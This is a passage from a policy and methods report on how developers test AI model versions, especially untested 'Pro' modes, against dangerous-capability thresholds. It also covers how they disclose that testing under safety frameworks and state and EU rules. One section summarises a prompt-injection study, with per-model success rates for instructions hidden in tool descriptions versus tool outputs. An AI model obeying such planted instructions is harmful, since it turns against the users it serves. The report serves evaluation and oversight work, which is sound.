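| 50% | 57.4% | 7.4 |
| 76% | 81.0% | 5.0 |
| 98% | 98.5% | 0.5 |

On a saturated test, where the standard version already solves nearly everything, Pro has almost no room to do better. A half-point gap there is compatible with a 7-point gap on harder tasks. Tests that are far too hard also hide the difference, because both versions fail nearly everything.

Evaluators should measure the gap on a sample from the same pool of tasks as the score they want to correct. If they measured it on tasks of medium difficulty, where the gap is larger, and added it to the original score, they would overcorrect. In the example, they would add 7.4 points to a score of 76, when the true gap at that level is 5. If the original pool is saturated, they need a harder test with a new threshold.

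They also need to choose the tasks at random, before seeing any results. Suppose they try to save money by running Pro only on the 96 tasks that the standard version failed. Pro solves 28 of them, which looks like a gain of 7 points over the full set because this sample leaves out the 8 tasks that the standard version solved and Pro would fail. Some of that gain might also be due to chance, since the standard version would probably solve a few of the 96 on a second run. If the evaluators instead use only the 304 tasks that the standard version solved, Pro solves 296 and seems to be 2.6 points worse.

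Evaluators can still account for cost and difficulty by dividing the pool into groups, choosing tasks at random within each group, and weighting each group's results by its share of the pool. This lets them include enough hard tasks without distorting the average.

#### Learning from tasks that both versions solve

Two versions of a model can solve the same task in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the full record of a model's work on easy tasks could predict its ability on harder ones. The researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, counted a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous six months had all solved it. Using only records of correct solutions to saturated tasks, they predicted the abilities of 16 newer models in science, mathematics, coding and hacking.

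The best method had another AI model compare pairs of records and judge which showed more ability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and hacking but not in science or mathematics. The method also beat the simple assumption for all six closed models tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the models' reasoning was hidden.

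Evaluators could use this method when a developer has run a strong version only on tests that are too easy. If OpenAI had run GPT-5.5 Pro on its saturated capture-the-flag tests, for example, it would have had records to compare. But the method estimates general ability in a subject, so evaluators would still have to convert the result into a score on a particular dangerous task.

### Correcting the estimate

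The corrected estimate for Pro is the standard version's score plus the gap:

76 + 5 = 81.

If the errors in the two numbers are independent, their variances add, so the standard error is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. The upper limit is then

81 + 1.645 × 2.5 = 85.1.

The upper limit is above 80, so the developer can no longer rule out that Pro has reached the threshold. The corresponding lower limit is 76.9, so Pro's true score could still be below 80.

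The errors are independent in the example because the evaluators ran both versions on new tasks. They could instead have run Pro on every task in the original test, which would have had about 450 tasks if each was marked right or wrong. Pro's own score would then be the estimate, and a score of 81 would have an upper limit of about 84.0. Other designs can make the errors reinforce each other, with an upper limit of 86.8 in the worst case. The conclusion is the same under all these designs because the estimate is above 80.

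A much smaller gap would also have overturned the rule-out. The standard version's upper limit was only 0.7 points below the threshold, so a gap of 0.7 points would have been enough even if the evaluators had known it exactly. Because they have to estimate the gap, an even smaller one would be enough. With a standard error of 1.5, the upper limit would be 80.1, above the threshold, even if the measured gap were zero.

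More tasks could bring the upper limit down to 80 only if the gap is very small. If the measured gap were zero and the versions still disagreed on 9% of tasks, the evaluators would need about 470 tasks. At a gap of half a point, they would need about 1,700. Above 0.7 points, no number of paired tasks would be enough unless they also measured the standard version's score more precisely.

A gap that is not statistically significant can still matter. If Pro had scored 2 points higher with a standard error of 1.5, the difference would not have been significant by the usual test, but the corrected upper limit would have been 82.1, still above the threshold. To rule out a dangerous ability, the evaluators need evidence that the gap is small, and failing to detect a gap in a short test doesn't provide that evidence.

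### Bounds when evaluators can't run the version

If outside evaluators have no access to a version, or its developer has not finished it, the evaluators can still report how large the gap would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, that is 0.7 points. Readers who know that Pro versions often gain several points would see that the rule-out is fragile.

The evaluators can also calculate an upper bound on the missing version's score by assuming how it works. Suppose Pro makes at most eight independent attempts with the standard version and selects one. Pro can't solve a task if all eight attempts fail, so its score can't exceed the share of tasks that the standard version solves at least once in eight attempts. If that share were 78%, with an upper limit below 80%, the rule-out would hold for Pro too.

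This bound is often too loose to be useful. With ten attempts, the bound for Sol Pro on GeneBench-Pro would have been about 54%, far above its actual score of 31.5%. The bound also fails if the assumption is wrong, for example because Pro reasons for longer, combines parts of different answers or has several agents divide the work. Outsiders often can't check whether the assumption holds.

An evaluator can also use past gaps to set an upper limit. In six comparisons on GeneBench-Pro, Pro versions scored 2.8 to 8.5 points higher than standard versions, so the evaluator could add the largest gap, 8.5 points, to a standard version's score. If the next gap is equally likely to rank anywhere among the seven, it has a one-in-seven chance (about 14%) of exceeding that limit. Reducing the chance to 5% would require 19 past gaps.

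Even 19 would help only if they came from similar versions and tests. GeneBench-Pro scores were mostly below 30%, where the S-curve gives a different gap than at 76%. The first version to use a new method, such as several cooperating agents, may also gain far more than earlier ones did.

### Predicting the missing score

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so evaluators can try to predict a missing result from the ones they have. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, about 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method converts percentages to log-odds, then estimates an overall level for each model and each benchmark, along with two further numbers for each that capture how well a particular model suits a particular benchmark. It fits all these numbers to the known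 scores and uses them to predict the missing ones.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points. This is accurate enough for a rough estimate of a model's level, but not for a close decision. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 5% of predictions are more than 11 points too low. Pro's predicted score would therefore have to be below about 69 to support ruling out a score of 80 or higher.

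They also tested the method on 27 newly released models, using only data on models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when they revealed one score for each new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last two figures understate the error because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model had 30 published scores and ten were revealed, a median error of 2.6 points would mean that only a quarter of the predictions for the other 20 scores were within 2.6 points.

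Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not test predictions for different versions of one model. They kept one setting per model because they could have read one variant's score almost directly from another's. But if the standard version is close to a threshold, evaluators need to know the small difference between variants. The public scores mostly cover mathematics, coding, agent tasks and general knowledge, and they may not predict a dangerous ability as well as they predict each other.

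Predicting scores without any test results is much harder. In a pilot study for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven PhD students predicted accuracy from written descriptions of the tests. Their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points from always guessing the mean. The study was small, but it suggests that an expert's guess at Pro's scores can't reliably replace test results.

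#### Scaling fits

A scaling fit extends a trend in size or computation to a larger version. GeneBench-Pro scores for GPT-5.6 allow a simple check of this method. Suppose evaluators had run each model only up to extra-high effort. They could have calculated how much the score rose per doubling of tokens over the last step, then extended that line to the number of tokens used at max effort.

| Model | Predicted score at max effort | Actual score |
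|---|---|---|
| Luna | 15.3% | 16.5% |
| Terra | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Sol | 29.0% | 28.7% |

The predictions are very close, though with only 129 problems some of this is luck. The step was also short, at most a little over one doubling, and only the length of the model's reasoning changed. The same approach can't predict the Pro scores because OpenAI has not published how many tokens those runs used.

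Extending a trend across models of different sizes is harder. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained* (2024) offers a reason why accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict, even from the scores of whole model families. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, argues that common methods don't sufficiently separate a model's size from its ability, which makes their predictions worse. The alternative it proposes predicted unfamiliar benchmark scores better than existing scaling methods.

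#### Why prediction is weakest for the strongest version

Evaluators can use results from both weaker and stronger versions to predict how a mid-sized version will perform. If the strongest version is missing, they have results only from weaker versions and have to assume that the trend continues. They also have the least information about the hardest tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models so far have scored on the flat, low part of the curve.

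The study of saturated benchmarks found that errors grew as new models moved further beyond the strongest model used for calibration, for every method except pairwise comparison. But pairwise comparison failed when the new models worked differently.

That happened in early 2025, when the first models with long reasoning became available. The researchers used models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of eight newer ones. Pairwise comparison worked well for the three without long reasoning, with a mean squared error of 0.24. For the five reasoning models the error was 6.20, and all five were better than predicted. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, still far higher than for the other three.

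An untested version is often the first to use a new setting or method, so the same failure is a serious possibility. That failure would make the estimate too low, which could lead evaluators to rule out a dangerous capability that the model has.

### Adding a safety margin

Evaluators who can't measure or predict the gap well can require the tested version to score below the threshold by a margin, which should cover both the largest plausible gap and the measurement error. In the example, if evaluators used the largest past gain of 8.5 points, the standard version's upper limit would have to be below 71.5. With a standard error of 2, its score would have to be about 68 or lower. Its actual score of 76 is about 8 points too high.

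A developer should choose the margin before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that lets the model pass. OpenAI chose the 30% trigger for its biochemistry tests in advance, but that figure concerned the difference between generations, and OpenAI did not present it as an allowance for untested versions.

The right margin also depends on the score on the test. A fixed number of points is too cautious near 100%, where scores have little room to rise, and may be too small near 50%. Evaluators can avoid both problems by setting the margin in log-odds and converting it back to points.

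### How much partial tests have missed

Two studies measured how far a partial test falls short of a fuller one. Neither compared versions of a single model family, so the gaps they found may differ in size from the gap caused by leaving out the strongest versions.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* compared an ordinary test, which hid an attacker's instructions in a tool's output, with a fuller one that also tried hiding them in the tool's description. Across 6,830 attempts on 13 models in simulated banking, office, travel and messaging systems, the ordinary test's estimates were too low by 9.1 points on average (median 1.4, maximum 65.8).

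Two models account for most of the average shortfall. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through tool descriptions. None of about 400 attacks on GPT-5.4 through tool output succeeded, but 29.4% of those through tool descriptions did. Without these two models, the average shortfall is 2.1 points.

They were also the only two models that would have passed a test with a 10% limit on successful attacks. An average over all 13 models therefore greatly understates the error for models that would pass a partial test. With only two models, this could be a coincidence, but there is reason to expect a similar pattern elsewhere, because a model with a low score on the tested channel has more room for a higher score on another. GPT-5.4's result also shows that a long test doesn't prevent this error, since 400 failed attacks in a row would normally be strong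 evidence of a success rate below 1%.

Past results did help identify the riskier channel. The researchers used three of the four simulated systems to predict which channel would be riskier for each model in the fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 59.6% to 92.3%). The predictions did not work as well for models from an unfamiliar developer. For model versions, this suggests that evaluators should, if they can, use the same family's results on similar tasks to predict which version is riskiest.

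#### What the 82% means

The 82% in the full title of the paper by Fowler and colleagues, which claims that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", is an average reduction in error rates. They took ten attempts from each of 21 models and assumed a perfect judge that found a correct answer whenever there was one. This raised the average score on 16 benchmarks from the best single model's 82.4% to 95.2%, so by this measure the benchmarks missed 12.8 percentage points.

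Relative reductions in errors can make small gains look large. On one Python test, the score rose from 97.4% to 100%, which removed all the errors but added only 2.6 points. On BigCodeBench, the score rose from 35.8% to 77.5%, a gain of 41.7 points that removed 65% of the errors. The 82% is the average share of errors removed across all 16 benchmarks.

Most of the gain came from using many models. One attempt from each of the 21 raised the average to 91.7%, and nine more from each added 3.5 points. A developer's Pro version can repeat attempts but can't use other companies' models, so its gain would probably be smaller.

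The paper's summary describes the comparison as "at matched cost", which does not fit the detailed results for the 82%. In those results, all the attempts together cost an average of $9.34 per question, about 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model. The comparison also assumes a judge that is free and never makes a mistake. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and believe that more efficient methods could achieve the gains for less. Until someone demonstrates that, the 12.8 points are best read as an upper bound on what selection could add, not as the amount by which a typical safety test falls short.

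### When a partial test is enough

Let c be the threshold, U the upper limit on the tested version's score, and G an upper limit on how much higher any untested version could score. A partial test is enough for a rule-out if

U + G < c.

In the example, U is 79.3 and c is 80, so G would have to be less than 0.7. Evaluators can apply the rule in four steps.

1. If a tested version has already reached the threshold and the developer applies the stricter safeguards to the whole family, they can skip further tests for that threshold.
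2. If U + G is below the threshold, they can stop, but they should publish G and explain where it came from.
3. If U + G is at or above the threshold, they should run the missing version on a paired random sample, unless the cost is out of proportion to the risk.
4. If they can't run it, the developer should treat the version as having reached the threshold or hold back its release.

In the third step, the evaluators can calculate the expected harm of a mistaken rule-out by multiplying the chance that the missing version is above the threshold by the harm the mistake would cause. A test that reliably catches the mistake is worth running if it costs less than that expected harm.

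The table applies this to the example. It assumes that gaps between standard and Pro versions are normally distributed with an average of 5.8 points and a spread of 2.3 points, the same as the six gaps on GeneBench-Pro. It also assumes that a test costs $6,000, as the accidental run of GPT-5.2 Pro did.

| Standard version's score | Distance from the threshold | Chance that Pro is above it | Harm that would justify the test |
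|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 4 points | 72% | $8,000 |
| 72 | 8 points | 23% | $26,000 |
| 68 | 12 points | 2% | $300,000 |
| 64 | 16 points | 0.04% | $17 million |

At 12 points from the threshold, the test is worth $6,000 if a mistaken rule-out would do at least $300,000 of harm. Safety frameworks set their thresholds for far greater harms, so cost is a poor reason to skip an ordinary question test at this distance. The last row is the least reliable, because six past gaps are too few to estimate how often a very large one occurs. If gaps between versions are as uneven as those between attack channels, the true chance could be much higher than 0.04%.

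A hacking campaign that runs for days with many agents can cost far more than $6,000 and take up scarce staff time. In that case, evaluators could start with a cheaper test of related skills and run the full campaign only if the missing version does clearly better. If even that is impractical before launch, the developer can limit the version to a small group of vetted users until evaluators have tested it.

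## What reports disclose and what rules require

In their safety reports, developers mainly describe the versions they tested, and readers often have to work out which ones are missing. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now cover such reports, and an EU code of practice covers the tests behind them. The main testing provisions in these laws and the code leave room for dispute about versions that share the same weights.

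### What a reader needs to know

To judge whether the gaps in a coverage inventory matter, a reader needs to know the exact checkpoint and settings, the reason for each omission, the evidence for each inferred result, and which changes would prompt a new test.

The table below gives this information for four versions of an invented model. Pro uses the same weights as Standard but makes eight parallel attempts at each answer. Cyber is Standard with further training for security work. Figures in brackets are one-sided 95% upper limits.

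| | Standard | Pro | Small | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Subscribers | Top-tier subscribers | Everyone | 40 vetted security firms |
| Weights | Final, saved May 4 | Same as Standard | Final, saved April 20 | Standard, trained further until May 11 |
| Test settings | Max effort, web search, refusals removed | Same as Standard, with eight attempts | Max effort, web search, refusals removed | Max effort, hacking tools, refusals removed |
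| Biology score (threshold 80) | 64 (67) | 70 (74) | Inferred from Standard | Inferred from Standard |
| Hacking score (threshold 50) | 38 (42) | Not tested | Inferred from Standard | 55 |
| Reason for omission | Nothing omitted | Three-week hacking campaign unfinished at launch | Weaker than Standard | Extra training did not cover biology |
| Evidence for inference | Not needed | None | 9 to 15 points below Standard on four related tests | At most 2 points above Standard on paired biology questions |
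| Decision | Below both thresholds | Below for biology, treated as above for hacking | Below both thresholds | Below for biology, above for hacking |
| New test if | Weights or tools change | Attempts per answer increase | It comes within 5 points of Standard on a related test | Any further training |

A reader can use the table to check the decisions. For example, Cyber's biology score should be at most about 69 (Standard's upper limit plus 2 points), well below 80. No such calculation is possible for Pro's hacking ability, so the developer treats Pro as having reached the threshold until the campaign ends.

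The reason for an omission and the evidence for an inference should go in separate rows. Cyber's extra training did not cover biology, so the developer gave the biology test low priority. But training for one purpose can change other skills, so the developer still needed the paired questions to show that Cyber's biology skills had barely changed.

The last row matters because a developer can change a model without renaming it. If the developer later raised Pro's attempts from eight to 32, the published biology score would apply to a version that was no longer available. Stating the trigger in advance also makes it harder for the developer to dismiss a change afterwards as too small to count.

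### The STREAM comparison

STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developed in consultation with experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 items in six groups. Three items concern the tested version: exactly which version or versions were tested, which safeguards were active, and how the testers elicited the model's abilities. Another covers results under alternative conditions. No item requires developers to list the versions they didn't test, so a report could satisfy the whole checklist without mentioning that some versions went untested.

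Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the three were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests. The three authors then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

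The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. The Claude report did no better than 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report no better than 5 of 19. The developers also left out different things. On a virology test that all three used, Google alone gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' scores, which the other two reported.

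None of the three reports described elicitation in full. They also didn't state concretely which results would have changed their conclusions about the model, so readers can't tell how much stronger an untested version would have to be to change those conclusions.

One of the examples shows how a report can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who relied on the first scores could have used o1's results as a proxy for o3's and missed the 9-point difference.

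Reed and colleagues caution that three reports from one season may not represent the industry, and that other people might score some items differently. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### What recent reports say about versions

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer models from nine companies, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. For each company, the institute looked for a statement on whether the released model was the one in the final round of safety tests. It also recorded any unusual versions the company had tested.

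| Company and model | Final tests on the released version? | Special versions or modes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Several snapshots, including helpful-only ones |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Checkpoints with reduced refusals, for outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No, but Google described the later changes | Deep Think mode |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Helpful-only version |
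| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Yes | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No statement | Versions without safeguards |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 | No statement | None mentioned |

The five companies with an answer in the second column are the five that returned the Future of Life Institute's survey, so the answers may be self-reported. The institute says it cannot independently verify individual company claims. In the institute's previous edition, xAI had a "yes" for Grok 4, but the company didn't return the newer survey and has no answer for Grok 4.1.

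Readers also can't infer much about coverage from a "yes." Z.ai has a "yes" for GLM-5, although the index found no details of the company's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI has one for GPT-5.5, but the same entry lists biology tests on pre-release checkpoints, which OpenAI has acknowledged differed slightly from the released model. The "yes" may apply only to OpenAI's own last round of testing. It is also unclear whether it covers GPT-5.5 Pro, which the index does not separate from the standard model in its account of OpenAI's capability tests.

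Google's report says it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on biology, AI research, misalignment and manipulation using Deep Think, a mode that spends more computation on an answer. For hacking, Google tested the model with and without Deep Think, and the model did significantly worse with it. The model reached Google's alert threshold for hacking, an early warning set below the capability threshold. If Google had tested only Deep Think, as it apparently did for the other risks, it would have underestimated the model's hacking ability. Testing only the mode that uses the most computation is usually a sensible shortcut, but this result shows that developers should check that it works for each risk.

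Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of the methods. Readers have to assume that Google used the same methods for both models unless the newer report describes a change.

Anthropic used extended thinking in most of its biology tests of Opus 4.7 but turned it off for the hacking tests, which it ran at the default effort. In the hacking tests, the model still had a separate tool for reasoning between steps. Anthropic disclosed these settings, so readers know that the hacking scores may not show the most the model can do.

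Anthropic also compared Opus 4.7 with the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored lower on both tests that involved predicting or designing biological sequences, and Anthropic cited this when it ruled out Opus 4.7's ability to help create novel weapons. The comparison supports that conclusion only if Mythos Preview was itself below the threshold for that ability. However, Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of two tests of political manipulation.

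Meta reported that its hacking tests covered the Muse Spark model and both the "Instant" and "Thinking" settings of the Meta AI assistant.

None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its model in the index. In such a trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Anthropic had run trials with the earlier Opus 4.6. Google's evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro included preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, but that trial used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results from older models are proxies for a newer model's results, so a report that relies on them should show how much the newer model has improved on related tests.

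#### OpenAI's later reports

The institute finished collecting evidence before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave separate results for all three models on many of its safety tests, which let readers see differences that an average would hide. On one set of attacks that plant malicious instructions in search results and tool output, the mid-sized model, Terra, was the most resistant, scoring 94.6% compared with 91.0% for Sol and 89.7% for Luna. OpenAI also said it ran its tests of disallowed content without the safeguards that its products add around the model, a kind of detail that STREAM covers.

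The report on Astra has a dated change log. On September 22, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the tests at launch. It also noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. With a log like this, a reader can tell whether a changed score reflects a new model, a new test or a corrected mistake.

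OpenAI could make the comparisons with older models in these reports clearer by adding the date of each model's snapshot to the column heading.

The index also highlighted models that only staff can use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, saying that outside testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use". For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. Those tests check how the model behaves, so they don't replace outside tests of what it can do.

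### State laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 contain very similar provisions on safety reports, which the Future of Life Institute summarises together. Some of these measures are already in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The duty applies when a large frontier developer deploys either a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Before or at the same time as the deployment, the developer must publish summaries of

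- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its own safety framework,
- the results,
- how far third-party evaluators were involved, and
- other steps it took to follow the framework.

Further training changes the weights, so a tuned model or a later checkpoint is clearly a modified version. Any dispute would be about whether the change was substantial. OpenAI's August update of GPT-5.6 Sol had new weights but scored about the same as the July version on most tests. One could argue that an update with so little effect is not substantial, or that nobody can know the effect until the developer has tested the new version.

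Pro modes and higher effort settings raise a different problem because they don't change the weights. If "model" means the weights, a Pro version is neither new nor modified, and its launch would not require a report. If "model" includes the software that runs several attempts and selects among them, a Pro version could be a substantial modification. OpenAI and its critics had the same argument about o3-pro. A regulator or court might consider how much the model's abilities changed. By that measure, there would be a stronger case for treating GPT-5.4 Pro as modified than for many updates to the weights, because it nearly doubled the standard version's score on GeneBench-Pro.

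Even if a Pro version counts, the first item on the list refers to assessments under the developer's own framework. If that framework allows the standard model's results to be used in place of Pro's, the developer could apparently comply by summarising those results again. The provisions would then require the company to publish its reasoning, but not to run a new test.

A developer can also publish its report on launch day. Outsiders who then notice an untested version can ask the company to test it, but only after people have started using it.

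SB 315 also requires independent audits. An auditor with access to a company's records could compare the full list of versions, including internal ones, with the tests the company ran. The experts on the institute's panel warned that the new laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously and companies don't treat them as a formality.

### The EU code of practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree to run tests that are at least state of the art, using methods suited to the model and the risk. The tests must also be reproducible, which is hard unless the developer records the checkpoint and settings.

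The code addresses settings more directly in an appendix on elicitation. Signatories must try not to underestimate a model, and their methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse it and the way the developer expects it to be used. The appendix's examples of suitable methods include changes to the amount of computation per answer, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning.

A developer that sells a Pro mode expects people to use it, so under this part of the code it would struggle to justify testing with much less computation than the mode provides, whether or not Pro counts as a separate model. The same applies to tools, and to fine-tuning if attackers could realistically do it. The code therefore seems to cover versions with the same weights more easily than the state laws' reporting provisions do. But the methods it lists are only examples, so a signatory could argue that it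 had elicited the standard model well enough in another way. To settle that argument, the signatory would have to show that its own setup did at least as well as the product.

China has no binding national rule on how developers should assess the most severe risks from advanced models. A draft standard in Shanghai lists dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and would require detailed reports on test methods. Until China adopts such a standard, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai largely decide for themselves what to test.

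### Company frameworks

The state laws refer back to the developers' own frameworks, so it matters a great deal what those frameworks count as a reason to test. Five of the nine companies in the index have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The Frontier Model Forum describes how its members decide which models need a full assessment. Some set a minimum amount of training computation, below which a model can skip the assessment unless it is specialised in a risky area such as biological sequences. Others consider whether the company plans a major launch, whether the design has changed significantly, and whether the model can handle new kinds of input. A Pro mode adds no training computation, so it wouldn't trigger a rule based on that measure. It might still need a separate assessment, because the Forum says that new abilities such as extended reasoning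 or computer use may require one, even if the model scores lower on older tests.

Google's alert thresholds offer some protection against gaps in capability between versions of a model. When a model reaches an alert threshold, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for hacking, Google can investigate further before the model is close to the capability threshold. If the distance between the two thresholds is larger than the likely gap between versions, it works like the safety margin that evaluators can add for an untested version.

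Anthropic relies more on judgement when it assesses AI research ability. It decided that Opus 4.7 had not reached the threshold partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and partly because the official responsible for its framework judged from staff's experience that the model could not replace senior researchers. That experience comes from the versions and settings staff use, so it is weaker evidence about any setting that customers can buy but staff seldom use.

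OpenAI's framework can require safeguards before a public launch. The company says Astra's hacking ability and capacity to act autonomously made safeguards necessary even for use by its own staff. Astra therefore needed safeguards by the start of internal use. Google has also extended its framework to cover internal use.

The institute's reviewers found that the companies rarely set numerical thresholds, which leaves the public unsure what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. Without thresholds, coverage is also harder to judge. If a framework prohibits only "significant" help from a model, readers can't tell whether a Pro version that scores 7 points higher would exceed that limit. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier commitments to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

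A framework could avoid the argument over what counts as a new model by basing the duty to reassess on measured ability. For instance, it could require a new assessment whenever any version or setting scores more than 3 points above the best one already assessed. The developer would then have to run at least a short comparison of each new version, including those with unchanged weights.

### Objections to fuller testing and disclosure

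#### Delay

A developer might object that testing every version would delay useful products. Testing four versions one after another, at two weeks each, would take eight weeks.

Evaluators can avoid most of that delay by scaling the tests to the risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare a new model with an earlier one on automated tests within days, while tests of the skills that are bottlenecks for attackers take from a few days to a couple of weeks. They can also start with part of a large test and run the rest only if the first results approach a level of concern. An evaluator could spend two weeks on the strongest version and run short comparisons of the other three at the same time, so the whole family would take about two weeks. The delay would be longer only if a comparison produced a surprise, which would be a good reason to wait.

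The Forum also describes developers who apply safeguards strong enough for any likely test result, then continue testing during a limited release. This approach suits a Pro version well, because the developer can launch the standard model on time and offer Pro to a small group until the tests are complete.

#### Cost

The Forum describes studies that simulate an attack with human participants as extremely resource-intensive, and suggests running them periodically on representative models instead of before each release. This is a reasonable use of proxy results, but only if someone runs the studies. By June 2026, no company in the index had run one on its current flagship model, so the newest human evidence came from older models.

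The objection is much weaker for automated tests. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens. If Astra used as many tokens as Sol did on GeneBench-Pro at max effort, ten attempts at all 129 problems would cost about $2,100. OpenAI already accepts a much larger recurring expense for safety monitoring, which has added 20% to its computing needs.

The reporting duties in the three state laws described above apply to large frontier developers, not to small companies, which could find even modest requirements burdensome. A smaller company that builds on another developer's model could also reuse much of that developer's evidence if the developer published its settings and results in enough detail.

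#### Dangerous or commercially sensitive details

A report that explained exactly how testers got the most dangerous help out of a model could guide attackers and reveal methods competitors would like to copy. Reed and colleagues suggest that these concerns may explain why no developer in their comparison described elicitation in full.

Most of the information in a disclosure table carries little risk of helping attackers. It consists of names, dates, settings, scores and reasons, and the price list already shows which version is supposed to be the strongest. A row that marks a version as untested could attract people looking for weak safeguards, but the developer can address that by restricting access until it has tested the version, which it should probably do anyway.

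For sensitive details, Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish as much as possible and give the rest to an independent third party, which can publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. Several developers already share details with government institutes. STREAM gives a developer credit for an item withheld for security reasons if a third party vouches for it. The third party's statement should name the versions and risks it checked, because readers can't judge coverage from a general statement that the developer's methods were sound.

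The third party also has to be free to report a problem. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether their outside testers can publish freely. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was still able to publish useful findings, but readers have to trust that nothing important is missing.

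#### Leaving the work to independent testers

Independent testers can also examine any version that the developer sells, without the developer's help. The accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro showed that a small team can do this. But outsiders can't get internal models or helpful-only versions. Independent testing can also take time. The Next Web noted that nobody had independently reproduced any of OpenAI's figures for Astra when the model came out.

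The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer can gather evidence from a deployment it can quickly change, but that this mainly helps with risks that grow gradually. Testing after release offers much less protection against a sudden, severe harm, and almost none once the developer has published the weights.

Independent testers also depend on the developer to identify versions precisely. A tester might buy access to a Pro version in August and get a score 6 points above the standard model's official result from May. The difference could come from parallel attempts, a July update to the weights, or a change in the default effort. If the developer gives every version a dated name and keeps the old ones available for a few months, the tester can run them side by side to find the cause.
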